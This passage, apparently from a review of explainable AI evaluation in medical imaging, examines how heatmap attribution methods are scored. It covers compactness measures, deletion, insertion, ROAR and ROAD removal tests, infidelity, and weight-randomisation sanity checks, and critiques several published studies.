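G = 1 − 2 Σₖ p₍ₖ₎ (d − k + ½) / d.

The even map scores 0 and the concentrated map 0.45. A map with all its attribution in one region would score 1 − 1/d, which is 0.75 for four regions but very close to 1 for a whole image.

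The last measure, the complexity term of the combined heatmap score ADCC, rescales the map to lie between 0 and 1 and averages the pixel values. If we divide each map by its largest value, the even map becomes 1 everywhere and the concentrated map becomes 1, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.14, with an average of 0.36.

| Measure | Even map | Concentrated map | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of regions at or above 0.2 | 100% | 25% | lower, but not zero |
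| Entropy | 2 bits | 1.36 bits | lower |
| Gini index | 0 | 0.45 | higher |
| ADCC complexity | 1 | 0.36 | lower |

All four measures favour the concentrated map. But if the disease is spread evenly over the four regions and the network weighs them equally, the even map is the correct one.

The measures can also disagree. A map with values of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 is more compact than one with 0.79, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.07 by entropy (1 bit against 1.07), but less compact by the Gini index (0.50 against 0.54). *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) found the same disagreement on everyday photographs, using six attribution methods and six networks. A method that put most of its attribution in a few isolated pixels did well on the Gini index, though the rest of its map was noisy. The paper's own method produced no such peaks but had little background noise,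 and it did better on entropy. Part of the difference may arise because the paper calculated the two measures from different renderings of the map.

A Gini value also means little without a reference point. In *SACX* (2026), a study on bird photographs, random maps scored 0.341, so the attribution maps' average of 0.589 should be compared with that value rather than with zero.

### How ADCC uses complexity

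*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* introduced ADCC to fix a flaw in an older measure, the average drop. This is the average share of its confidence that a network loses when researchers multiply each image by its heatmap, so lower is better. A heatmap that highlights everything leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score of zero. The paper demonstrated the flaw with a fake map that equals 1 at every pixel but one. On 50,000 photographs, the fake map's average drop for one network was 0.15%, against 26% for the best real method.

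ADCC therefore takes the harmonic mean of three quantities:

ADCC = 3 / [1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − drop)].

Coherency is again the correlation between the heatmap and a second heatmap computed from the masked image. ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low whenever one of its terms is low. One of those terms is 1 − complexity. The fake map has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is close to zero.

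*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* tested a slightly less crude fake, a map equal to 0.5 at every pixel except two, and its ADCC was comparable to that of real methods. This map only dims the image. If the network still recognises the dimmed image with full confidence and the second heatmap matches the first, ADCC is 3 / (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75. Grad-CAM scored 0.753 on one of the standard networks in the original paper. The 2026 paper replaces the average drop with a test that removes pixels in order of importance, and the resulting score is low for both kinds of fake.

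### What medical studies have measured

There is little medical evidence on compactness. The most detailed study, by Miguel and colleagues, used five public collections of microscope images of stained tissue: 58 images of breast tissue, 165 of colorectal tissue, 173 of lymphomas, and two sets of liver images (265 and 529) from an ageing project in rodents. They trained six networks on each collection, with and without two additions meant to improve the heatmaps, and computed ADCC for Grad-CAM on the 15% of images held back for testing, which is only about nine images for breast tissue.

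One of the additions should, in theory, work against compactness. During training, it subtracts ten times the entropy of an internal attention map from the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so it favours higher entropy. The map's values need not add up to 1, so the entropy term is largest when every pixel has a value of about 0.37, which would leave the map without contrast. The classification part of the loss counteracts this, and Miguel and colleagues evaluated separate Grad-CAM maps, so the effect on those could be small.

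Averaged over the five collections, ADCC rose for four of the six networks and fell for two, although the abstract reports five improvements. The largest rise, from 47.7% to 63.4%, came with a fall in the network's accuracy from 91.9% to 82.1%. Compactness can't explain the gains, because average complexity stayed at 0.16% for five networks and fell to 0.15% for the other.

Within each collection, the complexity values are almost identical for all the networks and match 1 divided by the image width in pixels, to within 0.02 percentage points. The liver images are 417 pixels wide (0.24%), the breast images 896 (0.11%), the largest colorectal images 775 (0.13%) and the largest lymphoma images 1,388 (0.07%). The values therefore seem to reflect image size, not the extent of the heatmaps. The highest ADCC in the study, 77.9% on lymphomas, is also hard to reconcile with the formula. With the reported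 coherency of 40.05%, ADCC could not exceed 66.7% even if the other two parts were perfect. The study chooses its networks and tissues carefully, but it gives no usable estimate of how compact the heatmaps were.

Roddan and colleagues used ADCC on images from 68 patients with one of three brain tumour types, taken with a microscope probe that surgeons hold against the tissue. On the same images, Grad-CAM scored 76.6% for one small network and 29.3% for another. Averaging ten maps, each computed with a random part of the network switched off, raised these scores to 77.7% and 48.0%. They did not report complexity separately, so the second network's maps may have been too broad or may have scored poorly on another part of ADCC. They observed that an averaged map covered more of the image, and expected this to improve coherency and the average drop. ADCC may therefore rise even when a map becomes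 less compact.

Outside imaging, *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026), which concerns language models in clinical neuroscience, includes the Gini index among its metrics for evaluating attributions. Compactness would seem especially useful in three-dimensional imaging, where a doctor has to look through a stack of heatmaps. Yet *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) found that only four of 32 studies evaluated their attributions quantitatively, and none of the measures it lists for those four concerns compactness; they cover location, faithfulness and the sum rule.

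### Changing the score without changing the model

Researchers usually process a heatmap before they publish or score it, and each step can change its compactness. For example, hiding every region of the concentrated map that scores below 0.2 leaves only the region with 0.7, whose share becomes 1. Entropy then falls from 1.36 bits to 0 and the Gini index rises from 0.45 to 0.75, the best possible values for four regions. Both scores improve because 30% of the attribution has been removed, although the network has not changed.

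A common form of rescaling can do this unnoticed. It subtracts the smallest value in the map and divides by the range, which turns 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 into 1, 0, 0 and 0. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* rescaled all its heatmaps this way before measuring them. Grad-CAM maps often contain zeros already, in which case the subtraction changes nothing, but it can matter a lot for a method that gives every pixel some credit.

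Smoothing has the opposite effect on these measures. If each region of the concentrated map passes half its score to the next, and the last passes half to the first, the map becomes 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Entropy rises to 1.72 bits and the Gini index falls to 0.30. These changes count as greater complexity, but a viewer may well disagree. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes research that treats smoothed attributions as less complex because they look clearer, and cautions that entropy may not match how people think of complexity.

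Resolution affects some measures and not others. Cutting each of the four regions into four equal cells and dividing its score equally among them leaves the map looking the same, with a Gini index of 0.45, but raises its entropy by 2 bits to 3.36. Some researchers correct for this by dividing entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of pixels. This corrects only part of the effect, because the concentrated map still rises from 0.68 to 0.84 of the maximum. Enlarging a coarse Grad-CAM grid to the size of a scan therefore makes the map appear more diffuse even when entropy is normalized.

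Comparing raw entropy across image sizes can be misleading. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* reports an average Grad-CAM entropy of 6.81 for images of 32 × 32 pixels and 10.20 for images of 224 × 224, using natural logarithms. The maximum possible values are 6.93 and 10.82. The maps of the small images have lower entropy but are closer to uniform, because they are as spread out as an even map over 89% of the pixels, compared with 54% for the large images. The logarithm also makes large differences in spread look small. On the large images, another way of training the network lowered entropy by about 5%, from 10.20 to 9.70, which shrinks the equivalent even map from about 26,900 pixels to 16,300.

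Resolution may affect some models' compactness scores more than others, which could change how the models rank. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) recalculated the Gini index and entropy of attribution maps at coarser and coarser resolutions. The values stayed fairly stable for the standard version of CLIP, an image model, but changed more for versions trained to resist small malicious changes to the input.

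Grad-CAM's coarse grid also limits how small a highlighted area can be. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* gives the example of a dermatologist who needs to examine the irregular border of a mole. Even if the network relied only on that border, a Grad-CAM heatmap would show a blob over the mole.

### Compactness against completeness in diffuse disease

In pulmonary oedema, fluid can collect throughout both lungs. Suppose four regions each raise a network's predicted probability of oedema by 5 percentage points, for a total of 20. A complete and correct attribution must show all four regions, and a map that shows only one accounts for 5 of the 20 points. Four equal contributions have an entropy of 2 bits, so any map over these regions with a lower entropy must misstate the contributions.

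However, the extent of the disease does not determine how large the map should be. A network may have learned to recognise oedema from the base of one lung, in which case a small highlighted area correctly describes what the network uses. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* discusses a measure that takes this into account, the effective complexity of Nguyen and Martínez. It is the smallest number of important features needed to keep the model's expected error within a chosen tolerance. This number is large if the network needs evidence from the whole lung and small if one corner is enough. But it can't be computed from the map alone, because it requires running the model with features missing.

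ADCC includes both complexity and lost confidence, so it can hide the trade-off between them. In the original experiments on photographs, Grad-CAM on one network had a complexity of 22% and lost 33% of the confidence. Grad-CAM++, a variant, had a complexity of 44% and lost 13%. Their ADCC scores were almost equal, at 75.3% and 75.9%. A doctor looking for one nodule might prefer the smaller map, and a doctor assessing diffuse disease the larger one, but the combined score doesn't help either of them choose.

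Majib, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Approach for Brain-Tumor Detection and Classification from MRI Images*, compared several attribution methods for a classifier that was right on 99.3% of its test images. LIME had the highest faithfulness gain over a random reference, 0.393, but they excluded it because its maps were too diffuse. They selected Grad-CAM++, with a gain of 0.240, for its balance of faithfulness, focus and overlap with the tumour. This choice is sensible if the map is meant to direct a doctor's eye to a tumour, but more doubtful if it is meant to describe the classifier, because one of the classifier's inputs is 70 numbers that summarise the brightness of the entire image. Adding these numbers raised the accuracy of this type of classifier from 88.6% to 90.5% on scans from a hospital in Dhaka, so they evidently influence its predictions. A heatmap that included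 their contribution would have to extend well beyond the tumour.

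## Removing the highlighted features: tests of correctness

A test of correctness, unlike a measure of compactness, has to run the network behind the heatmap. The usual test removes the parts of the image that the map marks as important and records how much the prediction changes. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) named the two standard versions deletion and insertion. They wanted a test that did not rely on outlines drawn by people. A network may recognise a car partly by the road under it, and comparison with an outline of the car would then penalise a map that correctly highlights the road.

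### Deletion and insertion step by step

The deletion test starts with the whole image and the network's probability for one class, usually the predicted one. A program ranks the pixels or patches by attribution score, replaces the highest-ranked group with a filler such as black, runs the network again and records the new probability. It repeats this with each following group until the whole image has been replaced. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of the image removed. If the attribution map correctly identifies what the network used, the probability should fall early, so a small area is good.

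Suppose a network gives an X-ray a probability of 0.9 for pneumonia. Removing a quarter of the image at a time, in the order of the map, takes the probability through 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Averaging each pair of neighbouring values and multiplying by the step of ¼ gives

0.25 × (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.375.

Removing the quarters in random order lowers the network's confidence from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and then 0.1, which gives an area of 0.575. The map's area of 0.375 is therefore better than chance by 0.2. Without this comparison, 0.375 would be hard to interpret, because the area also depends on the network's initial confidence and on how it responds to an image with missing regions.

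Insertion instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked parts first. A larger area under the probability curve indicates a better map. If the probability for the same map rose from 0.1 to 0.6, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, the area would be about 0.69.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that inserting the highest-ranked pixels produces the same image as deleting all the others. Deletion therefore tests whether the network needs the highlighted parts, and insertion tests whether those parts are enough. In the earlier example of a patient with two shadows on the lung, either of which is enough for the diagnosis, a map that highlights only one will do well on insertion but badly on deletion, because the other shadow keeps the probability high.

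The choice of filler also affects the result. Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred image for insertion, because restoring an oval region on a plain grey canvas can lead a network to classify it as a balloon. For deletion they used a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Gevaert and colleagues note that a constant value removes nothing from pixels that already had roughly that value. For example, blacking out the dark band of air around a collapsed lung would leave the image almost unchanged.

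### Infidelity

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores. A map with scores of 100, 2 and 1 gets the same result as one with 3, 2 and 1, although the two describe very different networks. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also takes the size of the scores into account. It generalises the sensitivity-n test of Ancona and colleagues, replacing their correlation with a squared error and allowing any kind of change to the input:

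INFD = E[(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

Here I is a change subtracted from the input x, Φ holds the attribution scores per unit of input, and E is the average over many random choices of I. I·Φ is the drop in output predicted from the attribution, f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop, and a lower score is better.

The earlier product model, f = x₁·x₂ for a patient with the values 2 and 3, shows how much infidelity depends on I. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives 1.5 and 1 per unit, and the plain gradient gives 3 and 2. If I sets both features to zero, the output drops by 6. Integrated gradients predicts a drop of 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 6, so its infidelity is 0, whereas the gradient predicts 12, so its infidelity is 36. If I sets only one feature to zero, the output also drops by 6, but the ranking reverses. Integrated gradients predicts 3 and has an infidelity of 9, while the gradient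 predicts 6 and has an infidelity of 0. If I is equally likely to remove the first feature, the second or both, no set of scores can have an infidelity below 4.

Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. The gradient is optimal when the perturbation I is a tiny change to one feature, occlusion is optimal when I sets one feature to zero, and Shapley values are optimal when I removes random subsets drawn from a particular distribution. A method can therefore get the best infidelity score because the researchers happened to choose the perturbation for which it is optimal. For images, Yeh and colleagues prefer to remove whole squares, because when scattered single pixels are removed, their neighbours still contain most of the lost information.

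### The out-of-distribution objection and retraining

Blacking out forty squares of a chest X-ray creates an image unlike any real patient's. If the network was trained only on complete images, its predicted probability may fall because of the squares themselves rather than the anatomy they hide.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs evidently still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network couldn't use it.

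Hooker and colleagues address this problem with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The method computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked share of the pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the modified images, and records its accuracy. They tested shares from 10% to 90%, with five networks for each condition. If a map is good, removing the pixels it ranks highest should take away so much useful information that even a retrained network does badly. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method did no better than a random choice of pixels. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, two ways of combining many noisy maps, did clearly better than random.

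ROAR tests a different network from the one the map describes. Gevaert and colleagues argue that it measures which features are informative in the data, since the new network can learn from whatever remains. Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies on the metal token in the corner of the X-ray, and the map correctly highlights the token. After ROAR removes the token, the new network can learn from the lungs instead, so accuracy barely falls and the correct map gets a poor score.

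An experiment that Hooker and colleagues offer in support of ROAR illustrates the same difficulty. They made a dataset with 16 features, four of them informative about the label, and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it held steady until the informative features began to disappear. But the formula for the data gives the other twelve features the same noise as the informative four, so they are suppressor variables, and the original model needed them to cancel that noise. Both results were therefore correct, because the test without retraining measured the original model's reliance on the features and ROAR measured the information in the data.

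### Filling the holes less visibly

Retraining also means that the new network can learn from where pixels were removed. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that must determine whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR removes pixels on that side, and the new network can infer the answer from the position of the missing pixels. This clue is clearer when the map is better. To test whether this happens with real images, they trained networks on only the outlines of the removed areas. On small photographs in ten classes, these networks reached almost 80% accuracy for one attribution method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

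ROAD ("remove and debias") is an alternative that makes removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels have also been removed, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together.

Rong and colleagues then ranked eight attribution methods twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once the least important. With a constant filler, the two rankings had a correlation of about zero, so which method looked best depended on the order of removal. ROAD's filler raised the correlation to about 0.6. With it, retraining also no longer changed the ranking much (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94, depending on the order), so they dropped retraining, which cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

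How well interpolation removes a lesion from a scan would depend on the lesion's size. Interpolating from the surrounding healthy lung should erase a small nodule, but a hole in the middle of a large mass would be filled with more mass.

ROAR and ROAD are both biased towards smooth maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of each bird photograph without using any information from the network. A retrained network reached 71% accuracy after they removed random single pixels, but only 28% after they removed one random rectangle. They also found that blurring attribution maps before testing them improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81, even though blurring can't add information about the network. A benchmark of this kind may therefore rank a smooth map above a speckled one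 partly because it is smooth, which matters in medicine because so many published heatmaps are smooth.

### Removing patches inside a transformer

Vision transformers allow evaluators to remove parts of an image without replacing them. Evaluators can leave patches out of the input, or block the other patches from using them. A convolutional network slides its filters over a complete rectangle of pixels, so any removed pixels need replacement values.

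Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, compared blacking out patches of everyday photographs with leaving those patches out of the model's input. As they blacked out more patches, a standard convolutional network increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", regardless of what the photograph showed. Its prediction changed rapidly even when they removed the least relevant patches first. A transformer with the same patches left out kept its original prediction much longer, and when the prediction did change, the new one was usually related to the original.

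Jain and colleagues showed how this affects the tests. They removed the top-ranked regions according to four explanations: the network's own LIME map, the map of an identical network trained from another random start, the map of a network of a different type, and a random map. For the convolutional network, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish a real explanation from a random one. For the transformer, the network's own map had the largest effect, followed by the map of the identical network trained from another start, and the random map had little effect. Random removal may even have an unfair advantage when the filler is visible, because, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, scattered holes can confuse a network more than an orderly hole does.

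Retraining the convolutional network with half the patches missing also reduced the problem, but a hospital can't check the classifier it already uses by testing a retrained one. For convolutional networks, including the chest X-ray classifiers described earlier, researchers still have to choose a filler.

### The breast MRI study

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, from September 2026, is the most thorough medical comparison of these choices. It uses the public part of the ODELIA challenge dataset, which has 1,022 MRI samples. Each sample shows one breast and is labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. The researchers trained a transformer on 792 samples, tuned it on 114 and computed all the scores on the remaining 116. The transformer processes each slice of the scan separately and then combines the slices.

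The researchers tested seven map methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use only attention weights. Grad-CAM and its variant HiResCAM use gradients, while Grad-SAM, GMAR and gradient attention rollout combine gradients with attention weights. The researchers removed patches in steps of 5%, using four replacement strategies. The first two replaced patches with "black" or "white", set ten standard deviations below and above the average intensity, outside the range of any test image. The third used the darkest value in the scan itself, and the fourth, attention masking, blocked the patches inside the transformer.

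The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a random order and for four of the methods. Lower is better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
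| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Under black masking, a random order scores about as well as the best method, 0.355 against 0.346, and slightly better than HiResCAM. Under attention masking, it scores far worse, 0.512 against 0.336. A researcher who had used only black masking could have concluded that none of these maps describes the network. All the scores under black masking are near one third, the average probability over three classes, which suggests that the network had stopped responding to the image.

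The failure may have a lot to do with how extreme that black was. When the filler is the darkest value that occurs in the scan, the gap between random order and Grad-CAM is 0.153, not much less than the 0.176 under attention masking. Many researchers who black out a region use a milder value like this. The result is therefore strong evidence against fillers outside the normal range of intensities, but weaker evidence against constant fillers in general.

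The paper concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the strategy, but the evidence for this is thin among the top methods. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout are the top two under all four strategies. Their order changes, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap each time. In insertion with attention masking, for example, Grad-CAM scores 0.637, gradient attention rollout 0.621 and a random order 0.505. GMAR ranks lower, but its exact rank is uncertain because the paper gives two deletion scores for it, 0.412 and 0.445, under what appears to be the same attention masking.

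The difference between class-specific and class-agnostic maps had a larger effect. Grad-CAM produces separate maps for "malignant" and "benign", while attention weights give the same map for every diagnosis. The deletion test tracks the probability of a single class, so class-agnostic maps are at a disadvantage because they also highlight evidence for the other diagnoses. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that evidence for and against a class would not cancel out.

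Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random, and that of gradient attention rollout from 0.336 to 0.409. Last-layer attention scored 0.407 and plain attention rollout 0.413, so the attention maps were about as good as most of the others. Part of the class-specific methods' advantage thus seems to come from being given the class that the test tracks. The absolute gradients may also have harmed Grad-CAM, which normally discards negative evidence. The researchers do not claim that their averaging is the best way to make the conversion.

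The classifier was weak: it labeled 57% of the test samples correctly and detected 53% of the malignant ones. The paper rightly argues that an explanation should describe a bad model as accurately as a good one. But a less confident network starts with a lower probability, which leaves less room to distinguish a good map from a poor one. It is unknown whether the same methods would perform best on a strong classifier or on another type of scan.

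### When deletion and insertion disagree

The breast MRI study cites *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025) as agreeing that Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout are the strongest class-specific methods. But that paper tested only these two methods, so it can't show that they beat any others. It used four transformers on 520 blood cell images and 117 breast ultrasound images, and reported that Grad-CAM consistently did better than gradient attention rollout.

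The study's own numbers are less consistent. On blood cells, Grad-CAM did clearly better on both tests for two of the transformers, DeiT and DINO. For the Swin transformer it did worse on both, with a deletion area of 0.82 against 0.60 and an insertion area of 0.52 against 0.56. For the standard vision transformer it did worse on deletion (0.60 against 0.42) and tied on insertion. On ultrasound it did better in every insertion comparison but in only two of the four deletion comparisons. The study also included no random order. If both tests use the same filler, a random order should get about the same area on each, as it did in the breast MRI study (0.512 and 0.505). The Swin areas of 0.82 for deletion and 0.52 for insertion would then suggest a map worse than chance.

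Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, had already found a sharper contradiction between insertion and deletion tests. They ranked six attribution methods on three networks, replacing up to 45% of the pixels with the average colour. Grad-CAM came first on insertion for all three networks, and last or second to last on deletion. Integrated gradients came first or second on deletion, and last or second to last on insertion. This comparison used only small everyday photographs, although the abstract also mentions medical images. It also computed Grad-CAM at the first convolutional layer, so the result may not hold for the usual medical heatmap, which is computed at the last.

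The two tests might disagree for several reasons. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion rewards sharp maps and insertion rewards more spread-out ones. Insertion begins with an empty picture, so a map that restores a little of everything helps the network recognise the image. The paper prefers deletion because it begins near the original image. The filler also contributes, since Rong and colleagues found that the two orders of removal agreed much better once the holes were hard to see. Some disagreement should remain even with a perfect filler, because parts of an image can be sufficient for a diagnosis without being necessary.

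Nielsen and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that neither test may be reliable, and proposed one that removes nothing. EvalAttAI adds a faint copy of the attribution map to the image, x ← x + 0.1a, repeats this several times and records how fast the accuracy falls. They applied it to medical images of colon tissue, skin lesions and blood cells. Only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently beat random noise. This is hardly surprising, because the test makes small changes to the pixels, and gradients describe the effect of such changes. EvalAttAI avoids the black squares, but it measures sensitivity to a faint overlay, so a radiologist can't use it to find out whether the network would still detect pneumonia without the left lower lobe.

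Random masks have also sometimes outscored established methods on medical images. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* applied a form of insertion to 2D slices of brain tumour MRI and to chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, using convolutional networks. The test starts from a completely blurred image, restores the highlighted pixels, and plots the network's performance against the amount of information in the partly restored image. ScoreCAM and XRAI, which score broad areas, did especially well when the researchers measured performance by accuracy. When they used the network's class probability instead, random masks sometimes beat established methods. The researchers recommend visual inspection alongside the numbers, but inspection can't show which map is correct, as the edge-detector maps demonstrated.

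These tests are also harder to interpret now that researchers can design maps to score well on them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises attributions directly for the insertion and deletion curves, and scores them by the insertion area minus the deletion area. If a method has searched for the order that produces the best curve, a good curve is no longer independent evidence that the map is correct. The paper therefore repeats the evaluation with different ways of altering the image and measures how much the scores depend on that choice.

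### Patient records and signals

Deletion tests also work on patient records, where a feature may be a laboratory value at a particular hour. The out-of-distribution problem can be milder here, since doctors don't order every test for every patient and the training data may already contain many gaps. But a gap can be informative. If doctors order a lactate test mainly for patients who look very ill, deleting the result may lead the model to predict a lower risk than replacing it with an average value would.

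*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) tested attributions for models that predict death from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two public collections of hospital records. It measured comprehensiveness (removing the top-ranked features) and sufficiency (keeping only those features). According to Sarpong and Commey, DeYoung and colleagues codified these measures. For one of the models on MIMIC-III, removing the top 10% of features lowered the prediction by 0.082 with the paper's own method, 0.057 with integrated gradients and 0.045 with attention weights. Averaged over removals from 10% to 50%, the drops were 0.149, 0.086 and 0.100 respectively, so attention weights ranked above integrated gradients on this measure.

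The drop also did not keep growing as more features were removed: with the paper's method, it reached 0.200 at 30% and shrank to 0.146 at 50%. The later removals may have taken away signs of good health as well as signs of danger, or the model may have been responding to an increasingly strange record. The curve alone can't distinguish these explanations. For integrated gradients, keeping only the top 10% of features lowered the prediction by 0.164, almost three times as much as removing them did, so the model needed much more of the record than those features.

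*Chain-of-Influence* (2025) ranks the features and visits in the records of patients with chronic kidney disease, and in MIMIC-IV, then deletes the same number from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. Other studies could easily copy this control. Removing the top group changed the predictions most, and removing the bottom group changed them least. Because each deletion leaves the same number of gaps, the gaps alone are unlikely to explain the difference, though some features may matter more simply because doctors record them more often. The paper calls this result strong evidence that its attributions are faithful to the model, but adds that it does not establish what causes the disease.

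*Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) also used ROAR, on recordings of brain activity from people with and without autism, with random removal as the control. The researchers averaged the maps over each group of participants for each facial emotion, so the test assesses which features matter for a group and could miss a poor explanation of one person's recording. Averaging also creates a risk of the leak that Rong and colleagues described. If each recording lost the features highlighted for its own emotion, the retrained network could infer the emotion from which features were missing.

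## Randomising and retraining the model

Researchers can also test a heatmap by changing the network instead of the scan, which is what a deletion test changes. If they replace the learned weights with random numbers, the heatmap should change, because nothing the network learned about the disease remains. If they retrain the network on the same data from new random weights, many doctors would expect the heatmap to stay roughly the same.

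### Replacing the weights layer by layer

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a network's weights hold everything it has learned from its training data, so a heatmap that doesn't depend on the weights can't help anyone find a fault in the network. Their weight-randomisation test replaces the weights of the trained network's last layer with random numbers, computes a new heatmap for the same image and measures how similar it is to the original. The test then randomises the remaining layers one by one, from last to first, and repeats the comparison each time until no learned weights remain. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large classifier of everyday photographs. Another version randomises a single layer and keeps the learned weights in all the others, which shows which layers a heatmap depends on.

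The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed as the weights were randomised, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that both pass. Guided Backpropagation failed, because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. This variant of the gradient sets negative values to zero as they pass back through the network, which produces much cleaner maps. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed too. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that all the methods that leave the backward calculation unmodified were sensitive to random weights.

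Whether Grad-CAM passes depends partly on the measure used. One measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they share no structure. By SSIM, the Grad-CAM maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird in the photograph was still visible in the map after several rounds of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. With the signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel values, so black pixels score zero whatever the model's weights. For example, suppose a linear model has weights of 1, −1, 0.8 and 0.4, and its input is four pixels with the values 0, 0, 5 and 5. Gradient times input gives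 0, 0, 4 and 2. With random weights of 0.3, −0.8, −0.6 and 0.9, it gives 0, 0, −3 and 4.5. Because the two maps share the zeros, their absolute scores have a correlation of 0.75, but their signed scores have a correlation of −0.30.

Even the plain gradient of an untrained network can look sensible. Adebayo and colleagues explained why for a network with a single layer of 3 × 3 filters. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby neurons are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an outline, so the gradient map traces outlines even if the filters are random.

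A companion test randomises the labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images these networks did no better than chance. The gradient maps changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. If a method produces the same map for a model trained on randomly assigned diagnoses as for one trained on the real diagnoses, the map can't explain how a CT scan relates to its diagnosis.

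Passing the test proves only that the map depends on the weights in some way. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator, then drew a bright spot at a random position, would pass because new weights would move the spot, but the spot would have nothing to do with the prediction. Reversing the sign of a correct map would also leave its test result unchanged. Adebayo and colleagues intended the test as a way to rule methods out, and wrote that they did not mean it as a verdict on existing methods.

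### Good reasons for a map to stay the same

A map that still resembles the original after randomisation does not always justify ruling a method out, because the resemblance may have nothing to do with the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the example of handwritten digits, where each picture contains one digit and nothing else. A correct map of the trained network highlights the digit, and the map of a random network may do the same because there is nothing else to highlight.

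Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which the maps from a trained and a random network ought to differ. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random one. On these tasks it did as well as the plain gradient. They show example maps rather than similarity scores and compare only those two methods, but a single clear case is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation does not depend on the weights. They also worry that the test, done carefully, is too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

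The order of the layers also matters. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, note that randomising from the output backwards leaves the early layers intact until the end. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a correct map must leave the lake dark whether or not the later layers are random. They confirmed this by keeping the first 12 layers of a standard network and randomising the rest. Layer-wise relevance propagation still highlighted the outline of a fish and the features of a face, and still ignored grass and water.

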